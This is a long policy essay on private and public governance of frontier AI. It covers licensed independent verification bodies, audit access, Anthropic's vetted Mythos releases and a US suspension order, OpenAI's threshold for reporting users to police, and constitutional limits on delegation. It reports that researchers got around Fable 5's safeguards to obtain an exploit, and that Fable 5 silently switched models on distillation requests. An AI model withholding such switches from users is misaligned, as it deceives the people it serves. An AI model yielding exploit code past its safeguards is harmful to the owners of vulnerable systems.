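Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was then a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation that calls the private examiners independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets standards for outcomes, licensed IVOs compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Fathom says the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate entities. Ball's private bodies would combine the last two roles, because they would certify against standards they publish themselves. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

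California's Senate Bill 813, which Fathom sponsored in 2025, was the first attempt to write private AI governance into law. It called the examiners multistakeholder regulatory organisations, and the state's attorney general would have licensed them. Joining would have been voluntary, and a developer that met an examiner's standards would have gained protection against tort claims over harmful use of its systems. The appropriations committee held the bill that year, and it never became law.

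Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argued against the bill in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. His main objection is that private examiners have no authority to stop a reckless release, so the penalty comes in court after the damage. A company that expects its next model to transform the world and make the company immensely rich may not care much about a lawsuit several years later.

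Leicht also points out that the reward attracts developers only if they fear liability. If a developer expected lawsuits over misuse to cost it $100 million a year, and certification cost $30 million, it would join. If California then reformed its liability law so that careful developers rarely lost, and the expected cost of lawsuits fell to $20 million, the developer would leave. Lawmakers who wanted to keep the scheme would therefore have a reason not to reform liability law.

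Demand for certificates remains weak even without such a reform. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panellists at a workshop Fathom held in February 2026 said industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong enough and venture capital was hesitant to invest. A shield might create that demand, and so would a legal duty to hire an examiner, which Congress is now considering.

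### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act proposed that the director of CAISI license IVOs and that large developers be required to hire them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some in the industry objected to the audits and the draft's data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft's successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the requirement to hire examiners. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In September it was still pending in two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

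The bill sorts developers by size and creates two kinds of examination. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety framework setting out its procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed them. The auditor would not need a licence. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

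A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. A developer that promised very little and kept its promise could pass the yearly audit and still fail the IVO's assessment. The IVO would also examine models that the developer used only internally.

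The IVO would have to report at least every six months. Suppose it reports on 1 March that a developer's protections against biological misuse are too weak. The Commerce Department and the developer receive the report at the same time, whereas Google's plan would let the company respond before the auditor finalised its report. By 15 March the developer has to tell the IVO what it will do about the weakness. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer has to send the Commerce Department its own report, including that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the IVO's original findings.

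The IVO could not order the developer to do anything. The bill requires the developer to answer the IVO's recommendations, but seems to leave later regulations to decide when it must carry them out. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. This process answers Leicht's objection about timing and gives developers the route of appeal that Hassabis's plan lacks.

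The weakest part of the bill is its definition of acceptable risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The IVO has to decide whether the developer has reduced that risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh. A model that promised to speed up cancer research could therefore pass with a higher risk of disaster than a less useful one. There is no agreed way to weigh benefits against risks of this kind, and each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. This would give a private body a great deal of discretion, although an official would have to approve its plan.

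That official, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence from the industry, ignored its own plan or fell behind the technology. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to apply. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing.

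The bill shields the IVO, but not developers, from liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This would probably make it easier to find people willing to examine dangerous models, since a single lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt a small firm. A careless examiner would also risk its licence and reputation but very little money.

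### Connecticut's pilot and the Illinois audits

Among these states, only Connecticut has enacted a law that creates IVOs. The legislature first put a pilot in an online safety act, then replaced that section with substantially similar provisions in a consumer protection act (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The governor signed the second act on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The original section scheduled the pilot to run from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030.

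According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of that section, the state's commissioner of consumer protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant says which risks it wants to examine, how much risk it considers acceptable and how it would measure that. The commissioner then signs an agreement with the applicant that fixes the scope. This departs from Fathom's principle of three separate entities, because the tester drafts the standard and the state accepts or rejects it. The arrangement suits a small state agency that could not write such standards itself, but it may also struggle to tell a strict definition of acceptable risk from a lenient one.

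Participation is voluntary, and the certificate gives much less protection than Ball's shield. A developer may show it to a court only when a private person sues over injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the IVO's approved scope. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure him. If the IVO had verified the model's safety on dangerous advice, the developer could use the certificate as evidence of care, though the jury could still find against the developer. If the IVO had examined only data privacy, the developer could not show the jury the certificate. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required also cannot use the certificate. The certificate has no weight when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

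The commissioner can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval, for example if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this exposes a material flaw in its methods. The state has to evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026). If the pilot starts on the original date, that leaves 18 months. Few injury cases would reach a verdict in that time, so Connecticut may have to decide whether to extend the scheme before any jury has seen a certificate.

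Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in early July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of reports, and neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according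 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois audits may never start, because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own third-party auditing and verification requirements on developers. The summary from Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the Act targets. Connecticut's pilot might survive because developers are not required to take part.

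| | Status | Is examination voluntary? | Who picks and pays the examiner? | What is the result worth in court? | Who can withdraw the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Proposal from 2025 | Yes | Developer picks; payment left open | Shield against most claims over misuse by others | Government commission |
| California SB 813 | Failed | Yes | Developer | Shield against tort claims over harmful use | Attorney general, who would have issued it |
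| FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | In House committees in September 2026 | No, for very large developers | Developer picks; payer not named | No shield for developers; the IVO has one | Under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted; planned start July 2027 | Yes | Developer | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Commissioner of consumer protection |
| Illinois audits | Enacted; audits from 2028 | No, above $500 million in revenue | Developer | No certificate | Auditors need no licence |

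In all five plans, developers pick their own examiners and would usually pay them too. The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance because of this conflict of interest.

### What an auditor has to see

Even with a licensed examiner, the value of an examination depends on what the examiner can look at. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include Ball, Bri Treece of Fathom and staff of organisations that already test models, gives the fullest account of this access. It lists the model's inner workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much access an auditor needs depends on the scope of the audit and how much confidence the public wants in it.

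Each item can expose something that tests of the finished model would miss. If a developer says it paused training after a warning sign, the computing records can show whether the chips kept running. If the board says it considered the safety team's objections before a release, the auditor can read the minutes and then ask the safety team. A model that never leaves the company can also do harm, so under the paper's proposal auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its hardware and how it makes decisions.

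The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. This scope is much wider than the FRONTIER Act's. An IVO could give a developer a clean report under that bill even if its chatbot had harmed many vulnerable users one at a time, because no single incident would count as a catastrophe.

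The paper also grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. For the leading developers, it recommends level 2 as a near-term goal, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no law can currently require an audit that would reliably catch a developer determined to lie, even if it gives auditors broad access.

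Access also creates a security risk, because an auditor's notes could help a spy or a rival. The paper suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers restrict the yearly auditor's note-taking and copying, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding months later. A developer's restrictions on a licensed IVO would have to be narrow, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

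Even a thorough audit goes out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. It also recommends periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by requiring an IVO to report within seven days of learning that an earlier finding no longer holds. Connecticut's IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change. Illinois's yearly audit best suits the slow-moving matters, since a January report could give a hospital little information about a model released in June.

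## Public decisions that AI companies already make

No licensed examiners work on frontier AI yet. Developers already decide, without any statute, who may use a model that can break into computer systems and when to send a user's conversations to the police. Their power over access drew the most attention in 2026. Anthropic built a model that it would not sell to the public, and two months later a US government order took the model's successor offline for everyone.

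### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Because such a model could help criminals break into a hospital's systems as well as help the hospital fix them, Anthropic released it only to users it had approved, a practice called vetted access.

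Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic explained that such organisations mattered because their systems make up much of what attackers can reach, but it published no rule for choosing between candidates that fitted this description. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

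Members of the project had a large advantage. When a partner found a flaw in shared software such as Linux and the maintainers fixed it, every bank benefited. But JPMorganChase could also use the model to search its own code for flaws, and a bank outside the project could not. If criminals had obtained a similar model that summer, the outside bank would have been the easier target.

Anthropic also controlled what partners could tell others. Its first agreements required them to keep the flaws they found confidential, and it lifted that restriction a month later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, had objected that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks, as Tech Brew reported. Secrecy can be useful because publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers.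 Governments and software makers have argued for decades over how long that secrecy should last, but in April one company, Anthropic, set the rules for its partners by contract.

The US government began to intervene in late April, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. An administration official cited the danger of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use of the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The National Security Agency was one of the model's users. The fear of misuse had some basis, because a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

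On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it described as weeks of close work with partners and the US government. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer criterion than the April announcement did, namely that a successful attack on each new member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements.

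### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards, and anyone could buy it. When a user's request touched on a dangerous subject, Fable 5 passed it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. But for requests involving distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's answers, it switched models without telling the user. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

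At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

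The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. But a senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's recklessness in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the government never published the order or its evidence.

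The directive's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. Before this directive, it had never applied one to all foreigners. The act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

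The order ended by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic also promised, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

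Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on foreign users. The week before the government lifted those restrictions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, also at the government's request. By the end of June, companies and federal officials were jointly choosing who could use the strongest American models, and neither had published rules for doing so.

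### European agencies ask for access

The European Union has a law on general-purpose AI models, but in spring 2026 it had to ask a foreign company for access to one. In late May, European Commission officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to learn what its Mythos model could do and to request access, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. Anthropic had declined that spring to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model, IAPP reported.

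Anthropic proposed in late May to let ENISA use Mythos, and months of talks followed about the type and scope of access. One issue was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The American order then complicated the talks further. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A source told Bloomberg that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original model, did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

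ENISA depended on two decisions it could not challenge, one by Anthropic and one by the US government. It lobbied for access, as a business customer might, and got an old version.

### Criteria and appeals

Anthropic made its rules much more precise in October, when it opened three levels of access to applicants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements for each level.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for teams that test power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. Anthropic stores users' data by default to watch for misuse.

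A security firm founded eight months ago by two certified testers could be considered for Red Team Access if it showed a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw, membership of a recognised response forum or a testing accreditation. Otherwise, it would need a business registration at least a year old, so it would have to wait four months. These are sensible signs of trustworthiness, but they favour established firms over new ones.

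If Anthropic refuses the firm, the founders can keep using Anthropic's ordinary models and reapply after seven days. The rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone else or require Anthropic to explain a refusal. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

| Decision | Who decided | Published criteria | What a refused party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
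| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic | Builds or maintains critical software | No appeal announced |
| Expansion, 2 June | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Attack on its code could be catastrophic; meets security requirements | No appeal announced |
| Suspension, 12 June | US Commerce Department | None | Anthropic negotiated; its customers could only wait |
| ENISA's access, May to September | Anthropic, under US restrictions | None | Lobby and negotiate |
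| Three access levels, from October | Anthropic, with the US government at the top level | Detailed for each level | Reapply after seven days |

### Whether a private company may choose

Political scientist Allison Stanger thinks Anthropic's restraint in April may well have been responsible, but she objects that a single firm made such a large decision with no public deliberation and nobody to answer to. She adds that the government's review process is as opaque as the decisions it reviews (Stanger 2026, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*).

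The objection has force because choosing defenders is a political decision, even when the criterion sounds technical. Anthropic's figure of 100 million people describes most of the June members and was not a minimum, but it shows what the company was looking for. An attack on the software behind all of Estonia's public services would be a national disaster, but Estonia has fewer than 1.5 million people, so the attack would fall far short of 100 million victims. Someone who thinks every state has an equal claim to defend itself would choose differently from someone who counts the people protected, and security expertise cannot settle their disagreement. A company must also decide what to do when a government it distrusts asks for the same protection as its neighbours.

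Anthropic's defenders can reply that no public body existed to make the choice. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticises the arrangement but concedes that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and no government could have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone. The company could not avoid the decision either, because selling Mythos to everyone would also have been a choice, made by the same people on the same authority. It would have exposed anyone whose software had unpatched flaws to attack.

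This reply justifies the decision in April better than it justifies the arrangement since. Anthropic wrote that month that an independent body linking the private and public sectors might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic still judges its own refusals. Even without a statute, it could give refused applicants reasons, publish statistics on whom it turns away, or let an outside panel hear complaints.

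The June order also weakens the assumption that a public decision would be more legitimate in practice. The Commerce Department is accountable in ways no company is, because Congress can amend the statute it acts under and the president answers to voters for its actions. Yet the department gave its reasons in private and imposed a rule of unprecedented breadth. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Just Security's similar proposal would let regulators test a model before release and withhold it if it crossed a predefined threshold of harm.

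Others doubt that restricting access matters for long. The European think tank CEPS (2026) argues that one company's restraint works only until others build equivalent models. It reports that the best closed model led the best open one by just 3.3 per cent on a popular ranking. Anthropic itself expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The Stimson Center concludes that governments should focus on faster patching and stronger systems, because restrictions concentrate power without stopping the danger from spreading. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. A few months' head start helps only if defenders use it, and Anthropic found that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

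A developer's power to decide who can use a particular capability is therefore short-lived, but it returns whenever a developer gets ahead of its competitors. In November, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted.

### Openings for corruption

Robert Klitgaard's formula for corruption is monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. In April Anthropic had a monopoly because it had the only model of its kind, discretion because it had published no rule for choosing between candidates, and little accountability because nobody could review its choices. Rivals have since reduced the monopoly by offering their own models, and the October rules have reduced the discretion, while accountability has changed least.

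The most obvious risk is that Anthropic favours its investors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all launch partners and have all invested in it. Fortune (2026) reports that Google held a stake of roughly 14 per cent, worth about $135 billion, and committed up to $40 billion more in April. Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025.

This overlap is documented, but favouritism is not. Any sensible list of companies that maintain the world's critical software would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, regardless of who owned shares in whom. Google also competes with Anthropic in AI, so Anthropic might have left it out if it were using access for commercial advantage. Amazon's conduct in June also counts against a cosy arrangement, because the investor's own researchers produced the report that led to the shutdown. Comparing applicants of similar importance,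 some of them investors or large customers and some not, would give better evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this without the list of refusals.

Customers raise the same problem less visibly. A reviewer who knows that an applicant spends $50 million a year with the company might read its evidence generously without being told or bribed to. If this became regular and predictable, it would be what Lawrence Lessig calls institutional corruption. Keeping sales figures from reviewers would be a simple remedy. An outright bribe is also possible, since access to a model that finds unknown flaws would be worth a great deal to a criminal group, but no such case has come to light.

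Scarcity can also help a company's sales. ITPro reported suspicions that Anthropic's caution was partly marketing, and rivals were soon pitching their own models to organisations, including European banks, that had missed out on Mythos. Anthropic planned to charge participants for the model after the free credits ran out. The patched flaws in OpenBSD and Linux are good evidence that the danger was real, and a commercial benefit does not show otherwise.

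Officials also have opportunities to misuse these decisions. The White House, worried about computing power, put the government's own use ahead of the companies that Anthropic wanted to admit. That may have been reasonable, but the government was also a customer using its authority to serve its own interest. Just Security reported that some observers suspected the June order was a punishment, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The government has published nothing that would confirm or refute this. An administration that approves customers one by one, as this one did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, could also reward companies that supported it, though there is no known example.

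### Reporting users to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Employees reviewed it and considered alerting the Canadian police, but decided against it and closed the account. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a local school, and then killed herself, DW reported.

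OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. No law set that threshold. In California, by contrast, courts and legislators have defined when a psychotherapist must act on a patient's threat of violence, so a therapist who gets it wrong can dispute how a known rule applies.

OpenAI has since loosened its test for reporting accounts to the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and the company said it would report the same account if it found it today. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, OpenAI told ministers in February that it had made this change "several months ago" but would not say exactly when. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI had a rule that would have caught the account but had not applied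 it to accounts it had already closed. The company learned that the attacker had opened a second account only after the police named her.

Wherever a company sets the threshold for reporting users to the police, it will make mistakes. Suppose its filters flag 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If it reports every account, the police receive 9,990 reports about people who were writing fiction, joking or angry. If it reports only users who name a target and a date, it might send 20 reports and miss eight attackers. Choosing between these rules means weighing lives against privacy and the harm a police visit can do to someone in distress.

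In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned against rushing to impose a duty to report. He argued that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report them, and he saw little difference with a chatbot. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responding to OpenAI rather than to Geist, said that internal review alone was not enough where public safety was at stake. The two positions are compatible, because a legislature could set a high threshold for reporting to protect privacy and still require companies to apply it consistently and let an outsider check.

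The province has had trouble finding out what happened. On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, asserting that one call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). By late October the company was also asking a court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

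OpenAI has the right to challenge that order. A user it wrongly reports to the police has no comparable way to contest the decision beforehand, and neither does a family whose attacker it decides not to report.

### Starbase, Texas

SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, became an AI developer in February 2026 when it bought xAI. It has unusually close ties to a local government. In May 2025 the residents around its launch site in south Texas, most of them SpaceX employees or their relatives, voted 212 to 6 to form a city called Starbase. The first mayor, Bobby Peden, was a SpaceX vice president. One of the two commissioners was a senior manager at the company, and the other had worked there.

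The city's powers come from Texas law, unlike Anthropic's power over access or OpenAI's over police reports. It can zone land and issue building permits, and its officials face elections and rules on open meetings. The usual safeguards are weak there for a different reason: the voters and officials depend on the company that the city regulates. Voting is secret, but a resident who loses a job at SpaceX may also have to leave the city.

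Texas normally requires local officials to abstain when a decision would have a special economic effect on a business that supplies more than a tenth of their income. They may still vote if most members of the governing body have the same conflict and declare it. Two of the three members of Starbase's first commission were SpaceX employees, so they could declare the conflict and then vote on SpaceX's permits.

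## The law on giving public power to private bodies

Starbase's commissioners can vote on SpaceX's permits because Texas law made Starbase a city, and a city is a public body regardless of who employs its voters. Hassabis's standards body and Google's FARO would be private bodies using federal power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give governmental authority to a private party without supervising how that party uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) derives the rule from the separation of powers. It adds that an unsupervised grant can violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have worked out the details in cases about coal, railroads, phone bills and horse racing.

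### Coal, trains and phone bills

A 1935 US law let the largest coal producers negotiate maximum hours and minimum wages with the miners, and the agreed terms also bound smaller producers that had taken no part. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The Court reasoned that an official is presumably disinterested, whereas a large producer competes with the small ones it regulates. A large producer might agree to a wage that its smaller competitors could not afford.

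Congress then changed the law so that regional boards of producers would propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority, even though the producers were as self-interested as before.

In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was a private body. A 2008 law had told Amtrak to write performance standards jointly with a federal agency. Freight railways, which own most of the track that Amtrak's trains use, sued. The Court ruled that Amtrak was part of the government because the political branches had created it, controlled its board, defined its mission and supervised its budget, so the private nondelegation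 doctrine did not apply. But a year later, a lower court ruled for the freight railways on due process grounds because Amtrak, though public, had a commercial interest in the rules it was helping to write for them.

The most recent Supreme Court ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerns a fund that subsidises phone and internet service with mandatory contributions from telecommunications companies. A private non-profit estimates each quarter how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the contributions. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court answered that the arrangement was lawful as long as the estimates had no effect until the FCC approved them, however readily it did so. The FCC also appointed the non-profit's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures.

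So the test is whether a public official keeps the final decision, though the official need not use that power vigorously. Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* notes that the Court found no real delegation to a private party, so it did not decide whether such delegations face any special rule. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that they do, because the Constitution's text does not prohibit them, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

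### Racehorses and the power to punish

The FCC's non-profit only makes estimates, but an AI regulator would probably also investigate and punish. The closest recent precedent is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress chose in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it.

In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's power to write rules because the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. Congress responded to the ruling by letting the FTC repeal, add to or change the rules, and the same court accepted that part of the law in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and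 Protective Association v. Black* (2026).

That June 2026 ruling nevertheless struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue, all without asking the FTC. In one case, a vet forgot to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance from his trailer. Two weeks after the ban began, the Authority's private investigators searched the trailer and found the buckets. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty and the FTC declined to review it.

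The FTC could have cancelled the vet's penalty, but the Fifth Circuit thinks such review comes too late, because the private body has already enforced the law. The court imagines a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. Even if the police department and the mayor could later review the tickets, anyone would say that the club was enforcing the speed limit. Many people also settle before any official looks at their case.

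The appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court relied on the FTC's review of penalties and its power to make rules, which could include one requiring the Authority to ask permission before it acts. The Fifth Circuit replies that such a rule would rewrite the statute's division of labour. Its argument is stronger for searches, which no appeal can undo, than for fines, which the FTC can suspend until it has reviewed the case.

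Parties from both cases and the US government have asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The government wants the Fifth Circuit's ruling overturned. The Congressional Research Service listed the petitions as pending on 8 September 2026. Until the Court acts, a private AI regulator with the Authority's enforcement powers would be lawful in Ohio but not in Texas.

FINRA ran into a similar difficulty when it tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure in which the expulsion would take effect before the SEC had reviewed the merits. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* that expelling the firm before that review was probably unconstitutional. Expulsion would put the firm out of business, so a successful appeal to the SEC might come too late to save it. The ruling was preliminary and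 did not stop FINRA from holding its hearing. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have gone further against FINRA.

Agency approval does not protect a private regulator from ordinary administrative law. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky found the horseracing Authority's fee formula arbitrary, although the FTC had approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026). An AI body that charged developers by revenue or computing power would have to be able to defend its choice.

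### The powers of an AI body, one by one

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, applies this law to AI in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he thinks the government's lack of expertise and slow procedures are a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority. But he finds the argument incomplete because self-regulation fails in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers, problems its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

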